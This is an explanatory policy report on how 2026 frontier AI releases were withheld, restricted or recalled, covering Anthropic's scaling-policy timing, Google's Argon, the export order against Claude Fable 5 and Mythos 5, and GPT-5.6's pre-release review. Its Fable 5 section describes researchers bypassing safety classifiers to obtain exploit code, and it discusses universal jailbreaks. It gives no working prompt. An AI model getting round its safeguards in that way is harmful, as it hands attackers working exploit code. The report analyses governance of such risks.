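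The author is less sure about the second rule. Anthropic published the discussion 42 days after staff got the model, but the 30-day period began only when the company made a determination, and it could choose when to do that. It is also unclear whether a risk that is "very low, but higher than for previous models" counts as significant. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, changed the wording of this rule, but by then 30 days had already passed since the internal release.

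A commenter who does not work at Anthropic defended the company. He thought that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they could not. He suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier document, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter rejected this defence and accused Anthropic of habitually implying commitments, missing them and then retreating to the literal wording.

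The commenter's definition is closer to ordinary English, but it leaves a strange gap. The rules would cover internal use and general sale but not the limited release that Anthropic chose for its most capable model. The author's case on the first rule is therefore reasonable but not conclusive. The second rule has a more serious flaw, because a company that decides for itself when a deadline starts can never be shown to have missed it. Requiring the company to make the determination before internal use begins would fix this, and Anthropic could have made it for Mythos Preview during the 24-hour review.

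The author concedes that the delay probably matters little for the largest risks, but is concerned mainly about whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist, since the company will face much harder decisions under similar time pressure. Publishing a risk analysis before giving a model to others also lets critics try to change the decision, rather than only comment on it afterwards.

### Gemini 4 Argon

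Google was a partner in Project Glasswing and soon restricted models of its own. In July 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, limited 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for security work, to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September it opened a standing programme for such releases, the *Fairwind Program*, which gives early access to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. These include some organisations that were not on Glasswing's list of large software makers.

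Withholding Argon was a much bigger step than withholding the July model, a specialised tool that few people outside security would miss. Argon was a general model that Google also recommended for software engineering, legal work and finance. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that only Google's own teams and the members of Fairwind could use Argon at first. More than 650 organisations had joined Fairwind by then, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They and Google's teams got a version without the usual restrictions on hacking.

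Google's stated ground was the risk of misuse. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was still strengthening safeguards against the use of Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development, and it wanted feedback from testers. It was also voluntarily giving the US government early access.

Withholding Argon put Google at a real but small disadvantage. On Google's own charts, Argon completed 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, compared with 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. By VentureBeat's count, Argon led outright on 12 of 18 benchmarks. Each week Google held the model back gave those rivals time to catch up. Meanwhile, thousands of Google employees were using it. Its agents rewrote part of a video decoder, which now runs 2.7 times faster than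 the version they started from. They also helped to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres.

Fairwind's size brings a risk that Glasswing largely avoided. If each member independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting the unrestricted model be misused, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password, the probability of at least one such case would be about 5% for 51 organisations and about 48% for 650. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and Google can watch how members use a model it hosts. But once the most important defenders have joined, each new one adds less protection, while the risk of misuse keeps growing.

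### Who decides at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Google must then prepare safeguards and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that risk.

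This rule has a better default than OpenAI's because a launch has to wait if the governance function does nothing, whereas OpenAI's would go ahead if its board didn't act. But Google doesn't identify the governance function. The framework's section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" and says that responsibilities are clearly defined, but it names no committee, office or person. The governance function could be the Advanced Technology Review Council, which held back emotion-reading services in 2020, or a group unknown outside Google. Kavukcuoglu announced the decision on Argon, but he may not have made it.

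This unnamed body has much discretion. It can allow a low-risk release, for example to "a small number of trusted testers", without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. "Small number" has no set limit, though 650 organisations seems high. The safeguards against misuse are also mandatory only for releases outside the company. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff, so it could give them Argon with the hacking restrictions removed.

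Google can also count the added risk of releasing a model as low if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This marginal-risk argument has the same drawback as OpenAI's clause about its competitors, although OpenAI at least promises to announce publicly when it relaxes its requirements. When Google withheld Argon, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost four weeks. Google could not simply have cited Astra to justify releasing Argon, because Astra had extensive safeguards and Argon's were unfinished.

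Google DeepMind had published four versions of the framework by April 2026, the first in May 2024. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is so new, but it means a rule in force when a model enters training may change before the model is released.

### Thirteen days

On the day Google announced Argon, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would widen to subscribers of AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, once the company was convinced that the model was robust enough. The release on 13 October was broader. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*, under the headline "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Consumers needed a paid plan. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that subscribers to AI Ultra and the cheaper AI Pro could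 use the model in the Gemini app and in Google Search.

Thirteen days is very little time for defenders to fix software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details, and users then have to install the fix. A Fairwind member that used Argon to find a serious flaw on the first day would probably not have fixed it everywhere by 13 October.

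The delay makes more sense as time to finish the safeguards. Google designed the ordinary version of Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If those safeguards work, the public received a general assistant while defenders kept an advantage in hacking that could last longer than the 13 days. How long it lasts depends on how soon someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards. OpenAI divided access to Astra in the same way.

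## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. By contrast, Anthropic and Google chose to withhold Mythos Preview and Argon, and the people they excluded did not lose access they already had.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public. It had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

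At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, but not permanent US residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

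| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched the models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdrew the order | No customers | Approved US organisations |
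| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

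Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the technique had turned up a few simple, known flaws and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In later, more thorough tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

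Part of Anthropic's argument depends on how the safeguards work. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who tricks a classifier into allowing one of these requests gains very little. Anthropic said Amazon's bypass was of this kind. It was much more worried about a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help, and wrote that no tester had found one for Fable 5.

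*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a different reason for keeping the model offline, which an unnamed official gave Axios. The official said the government first had to harden its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks.

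If the government issued the order because the safeguards were faulty, it should have lasted until Anthropic fixed them, but if the government needed time to prepare, it should have lasted until the government was ready. The first explanation fits better, because the department withdrew the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

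Anthropic's comparison with other models is a marginal-risk argument. It is a good argument about the flaws in Amazon's report, but less useful for judging what else the bypass might have reached. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is a far stronger hacker than Haiku 4.5, so officials could reasonably worry that a classifier that had failed on an easy task would fail on a hard one. The government published no evidence that this had happened. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the new safeguards and the old ones, which the department had treated as inadequate, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

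### How an "is-informed" letter works

Export controls normally work through public rules that list which goods and technologies need a licence. An "is-informed" letter applies to one company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses these letters in four steps:

1. Officials decide that a certain kind of export carries a danger named in the regulations, such as helping a foreign military intelligence service.
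2. The department privately informs the exporter, in writing, that this export now needs a licence. It does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments.
3. The requirement takes effect immediately. The company can stop the export or apply for a licence. If it does neither, it breaks the law, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Anthropic's letter carried a threat of prosecution.
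4. The department can later narrow or withdraw the requirement.

The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that they often came before broader public restrictions. Those letters cut a chipmaker off from some of its customers, while the order to Anthropic covered all of its foreign customers and, in practice, all of its American ones too.

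Lutnick narrowed the order on 26 June. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes his finding that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

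### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws plausibly qualifies. The section also sets procedural rules. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice. They believed the act required both before the department could identify the models as an emerging technology.

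The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, is the usual basis for an is-informed letter about foreign spies. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner.

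A ban on foreigners is a poor remedy for a bypass that anyone can use. Covering all foreigners would keep a Russian intelligence officer from getting access by posing as a Canadian, but he could just as easily pose as an American, and the order left Americans legally free to use both models. The order contained the risk only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans and shut everyone out. Transformer argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted it.

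### What was exported

Neither provision applies unless Anthropic was exporting something. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her code, her question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back. The export could be the model's weights, her access to the model or the answer.

The weights are the easiest to treat as a controlled technology. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 put some model weights under export control, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The Toronto programmer never receives the weights anyway. Rozenshtein notes that controlling them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might have needed to help fix the problem.

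The order instead treated the models themselves as the controlled item and access to them as the export. Both steps were new. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before controlled an AI model as distinct from its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had found that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Congress was still considering the bill in June.

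For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology to a French engineer in California has legally exported it to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable 5 counts as a release, because the user sees only answers and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

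Rozenshtein suggests treating the answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory fits the danger best, because an attacker would benefit from the answers, not from access itself. It would also justify a much narrower order, since giving the programmer in Toronto a corrected line of code is harmless. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

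### The cost of acting after launch

The government could have objected before launch. Anthropic says US officials, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A refusal then would have disappointed people waiting for the model, but nobody would have built anything on it yet.

By 12 June, people were already using the models. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, used Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. The order therefore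 took a defensive tool away from some of the people it was meant to help protect.

The immediate damage was probably smaller than some of those affected claimed. All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, and customers had had the new ones for only three days. The same order six months later would have done far more harm. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". It is hard to see how a company could come to depend so completely on a product in three days.

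The damage to trust may last longer. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He cites satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment as earlier examples. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate attempt to cut them off. But a hospital or bank choosing a supplier cares more about whether it could lose access to its model than about the reason.

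Refusing to release a model is less disruptive than withdrawing a hosted one later, but it can't fully replace the power to withdraw. Some weaknesses appear only once many people use the model, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

### Who reviewed the decision

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but their formal approval isn't required for an is-informed letter. Kessler's answer explains the normal practice for such letters but does not settle whether section 4817 required more, which the four House members had asked in June.

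Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported warning. He would not confirm it, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department, and named CAISI. The department has published no evaluation supporting the order. The only account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, and it is favourable to Fable 5.

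Legion sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a suspension in the meantime. Anthropic, which was trying to negotiate a resolution, did not join the case.

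The case ended before a court ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice of 31 July from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped its suit after access returned. The order was in force for 18 days, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and another short order might also end before a judge can rule.

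### Speed, secrecy and a single target

The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for companies is whether someone can stop a release. By that test, the government's power looks more real than most, because a named official signed the order on a known date and the models went offline within hours. The test does not cover the objections to the June order, which are about how the government used that power.

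There is a good case for a power this fast. If a bypass gave attackers a working weapon, a public rule that took months to write would come too late. A company that has just launched its best model also has an obvious incentive to consider a flaw minor, and the government may know from secret intelligence that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

The same case supports some secrecy, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers. Keeping the details from the company that has to fix the bypass is much harder to justify. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Sacks's account, in which Anthropic refused to fix the problem, implies the company already knew enough to act. The House members asked when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond. Without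 those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a last resort.

The government also acted against only one developer. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the order, which made it easy to suspect a grudge. But there was an innocent reason to treat Fable 5 differently. Its underlying model was better at hacking than its rivals, so a failure of its safeguards would expose more. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only concern. However, the department never gave this explanation, and a secret order to a company already in dispute with the government will look like retaliation whatever the motive.

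The most serious objection to the order is that it stated no standard, because this affects every developer. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling every model with one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases. The government presumably did not intend such a strict rule, but it published no other, nor did it publish what Anthropic had to do to end the order. Lutnick cited "significant progress" on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026), and four days later wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. A developer can't work out from this how much progress is enough. The word "approve" also suggests a licensing system, although an executive order ten days before the letter had set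 up only voluntary reviews.

Anthropic has started drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could learn it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. A shared scale would help officials as well as companies, but most of the companies drafting it sell AI models, so a government would want to do its own scoring. It would also have to decide which score justifies taking a model offline.

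### Anthropic's case for a blocking power

Anthropic objected to this order but not to the government having the power to stop a release. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the company's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

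The proposal, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research. They would also have to publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines based on the company's worldwide revenue that rose with repeated violations. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

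The thresholds would exempt most of Anthropic's smaller rivals, which weakens the charge that it wants to burden them. The proposal would also bind Anthropic. Anthropic's complaint in June was consistent with what it had asked for, because it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, the government would have had to show that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The evidence Anthropic described would not have met that standard, though the government may have had more.

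Independent evaluation suits a decision before launch better than an emergency afterwards. If someone found a universal jailbreak, a careful outside review might take weeks, and attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime. A law could allow an immediate order in such cases but make it expire after, say, seven days unless officials gave the company their evidence and persuaded a judge in a closed hearing. Under such a law, the government could have taken Fable 5 offline just as quickly on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its reasons by 19 June.

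## GPT-5.6 and the US government's review before release

President Trump signed an order meant to give officials an earlier look at models such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with the developers' consent. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced those two models offline. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers instead of the public, at the government's request. Officials made the request before they had finished writing the rules for such reviews. OpenAI opened the model to everyone 13 days after the limited release.

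### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

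The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

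Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for three weeks, the public would wait 51 days.

The order lets officials inspect a model and help choose its first users, but it gives them no power to delay, attach conditions to or veto a release. It does not specify what happens if the tests reveal a danger. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing partners. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

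One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but the order elsewhere preserves every department's existing powers. The Commerce Department relied on such a power when it acted against Anthropic.

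Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, designates the models. The NSA is well placed to judge hacking skill because it breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones. But the government is also a future customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, that tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Agencies that want to use a model may find it harder to be neutral about its release. The order does require rules on how the government may use the models it receives.

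### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes this to concerns that David Sacks reportedly raised. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to CBS News, and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

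The White House never released the draft, and accounts of it conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that it proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A legal commentary on Mondaq also mentions a 90-day review but does not call it compulsory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as "nearly identical". These accounts can't all be right about whether the testing was compulsory, though they could all be roughly right about its length if the two versions shared a structure and differed mainly in the number of days.

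If Trump rejected compulsory testing in May, the June request to OpenAI brought back part of what he had rejected. If the May draft was voluntary, like the June request, he had only shortened the review.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public straight away, and showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Associated Press) that Sam Altman discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

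OpenAI was more guarded in public. When it announced the limited preview on 26 June, it described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that the government had to approve them.

Government records support what Altman told his staff. In October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had to describe the documents it was withholding in a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's list, which includes 28 records, nearly all emails, informing AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. The earliest of these records is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview. The list does not name the companies or models,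 so some records may concern Mythos 5, which the government partly released on the same day as the preview.

OpenAI did not think that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version at issue, was too dangerous to release. It said Sol was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. This argument is odd because OpenAI's chief executive introduced the same phased release on social media with the words "Bad news". OpenAI also said that such a government access process should not become "the long-term default".

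The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July.

It is hard to tell what the 13 days achieved. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Outsiders therefore lost the most obvious source from which they might have learned whether the government found a problem, whether OpenAI fixed it, or whether officials just needed time to look.

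### If OpenAI had said no

OpenAI could have declined without breaking the order, which contains no penalties. But the Commerce Department could then have sent it the kind of letter it had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the framework. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, could not tell its foreign customers from Americans, it would have had to shut out everyone.

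Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model and is certain that OpenAI took note. This is very plausible because Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the preview. But Conner cites no document or witness to show that an official threatened OpenAI, or that fear of a similar letter was the deciding reason it agreed.

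The closest example of a company refusing the government is Anthropic's dispute over Fable 5. According to Sacks, the letter came after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. If he is right, the government was willing to compel a company that refused its request. But the dispute concerned a reported bypass in a model already on sale, so it doesn't show that officials would have acted against a company just for skipping a voluntary review.

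Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 18 days, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13. Counting only days lost, agreeing to the delay would have made sense only if refusing had a more than 13/18 chance, or about 72%, of leading to a shutdown. But OpenAI did not know either number in June, and a day of shutdown is worse than a day of delay because customers lose something they are already using.

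OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It was exploring a stock market flotation, which a public fight with the government would have hurt, and it had a contract to provide AI for classified military systems. A person familiar with the talks over the later framework said it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). OpenAI may also have considered a short delay reasonable, given the uncertainty it described.

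Messages between OpenAI and the government from before 25 June could settle much of this. Protect Democracy alleges that the two sides negotiated a private agreement in late June, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The 28 withheld records may not help, because they concern which customers officials cleared, not what officials said when they first asked OpenAI to hold back.

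### The framework nobody may read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, just before their deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

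Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to reporters, chiefly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

| Question | What reporters learned | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define either term |
| When does the review happen? | During the 30 days before release, on a model as close to its final form as possible | What happens if officials need more time |
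| Who reviews the model? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who has the final say |
| Who can use it meanwhile? | Employees get only limited access, in high-security environments with detailed logs | How strict the limits are |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | Who they are, and whether allied governments qualify |

Nolan reads the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would slow internal use. Review might then deprive a developer, for a month, of much of the advantage that Anthropic and Google kept by withholding Mythos Preview and Argon only from outsiders.

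The framework excludes open models, those with downloadable weights, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Yet the risks make review before release more important for open models, because a developer can't recall downloaded weights. The exclusion applies to American companies that publish weights as well as to Chinese developers, whom the government could hardly expect to volunteer. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

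Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When reporters asked for the framework in August, a White House official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) then described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records that Protect Democracy was still seeking, including the framework.

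The office withheld the framework under several legal exemptions, including one for national security secrets that applies only to classified information. The official's remark in August implied that the framework was not classified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, but it has not explained the change. The office also withheld a draft order of 24 May, which it had pointed to for the framework's legal authority and which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. The draft dates from after the cancelled signing and before Trump signed the final order.

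Officials continued to clear partners for early access until at least 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general launch. Google gave the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release in July, as it later did with Argon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. If officials reviewed Astra, they either began before the warning or took less than the full 30 days. The withheld records end too early to show how the government handled GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

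### Whether this is licensing

Conner argues that the government has created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. He works for a left-leaning think tank, but critics on the right agree with him. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute as saying that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

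A comparison with ordinary licensing helps to test the claim:

| Feature of ordinary licensing | How the government handled GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids release without approval | No such law applied to GPT-5.6 |
| Officials decide who may have the product | Yes, during the preview, by Altman's account |
| Officials approve the general launch | Axios reported that they gave a "green light" |
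| Applicants can read the standard they must meet | The government published no standard |
| Applicants can appeal | The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court |

Conner is therefore largely right about GPT-5.6, since officials controlled who got the model and apparently when everyone else could have it. But OpenAI lacked some of the protections that a licence applicant usually has. A company refused a building permit can normally read the rules, demand reasons and challenge the decision. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained on the day of the preview that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." She overstated the lack of law, because the government could have used export controls, but officials had not yet finished the process that the order required.

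Conner's claim that the government contradicted its own order is weaker. The order does not authorise licensing, but it does not forbid an export restriction under another law either, so the government acted against the purpose of a voluntary scheme without violating its wording.

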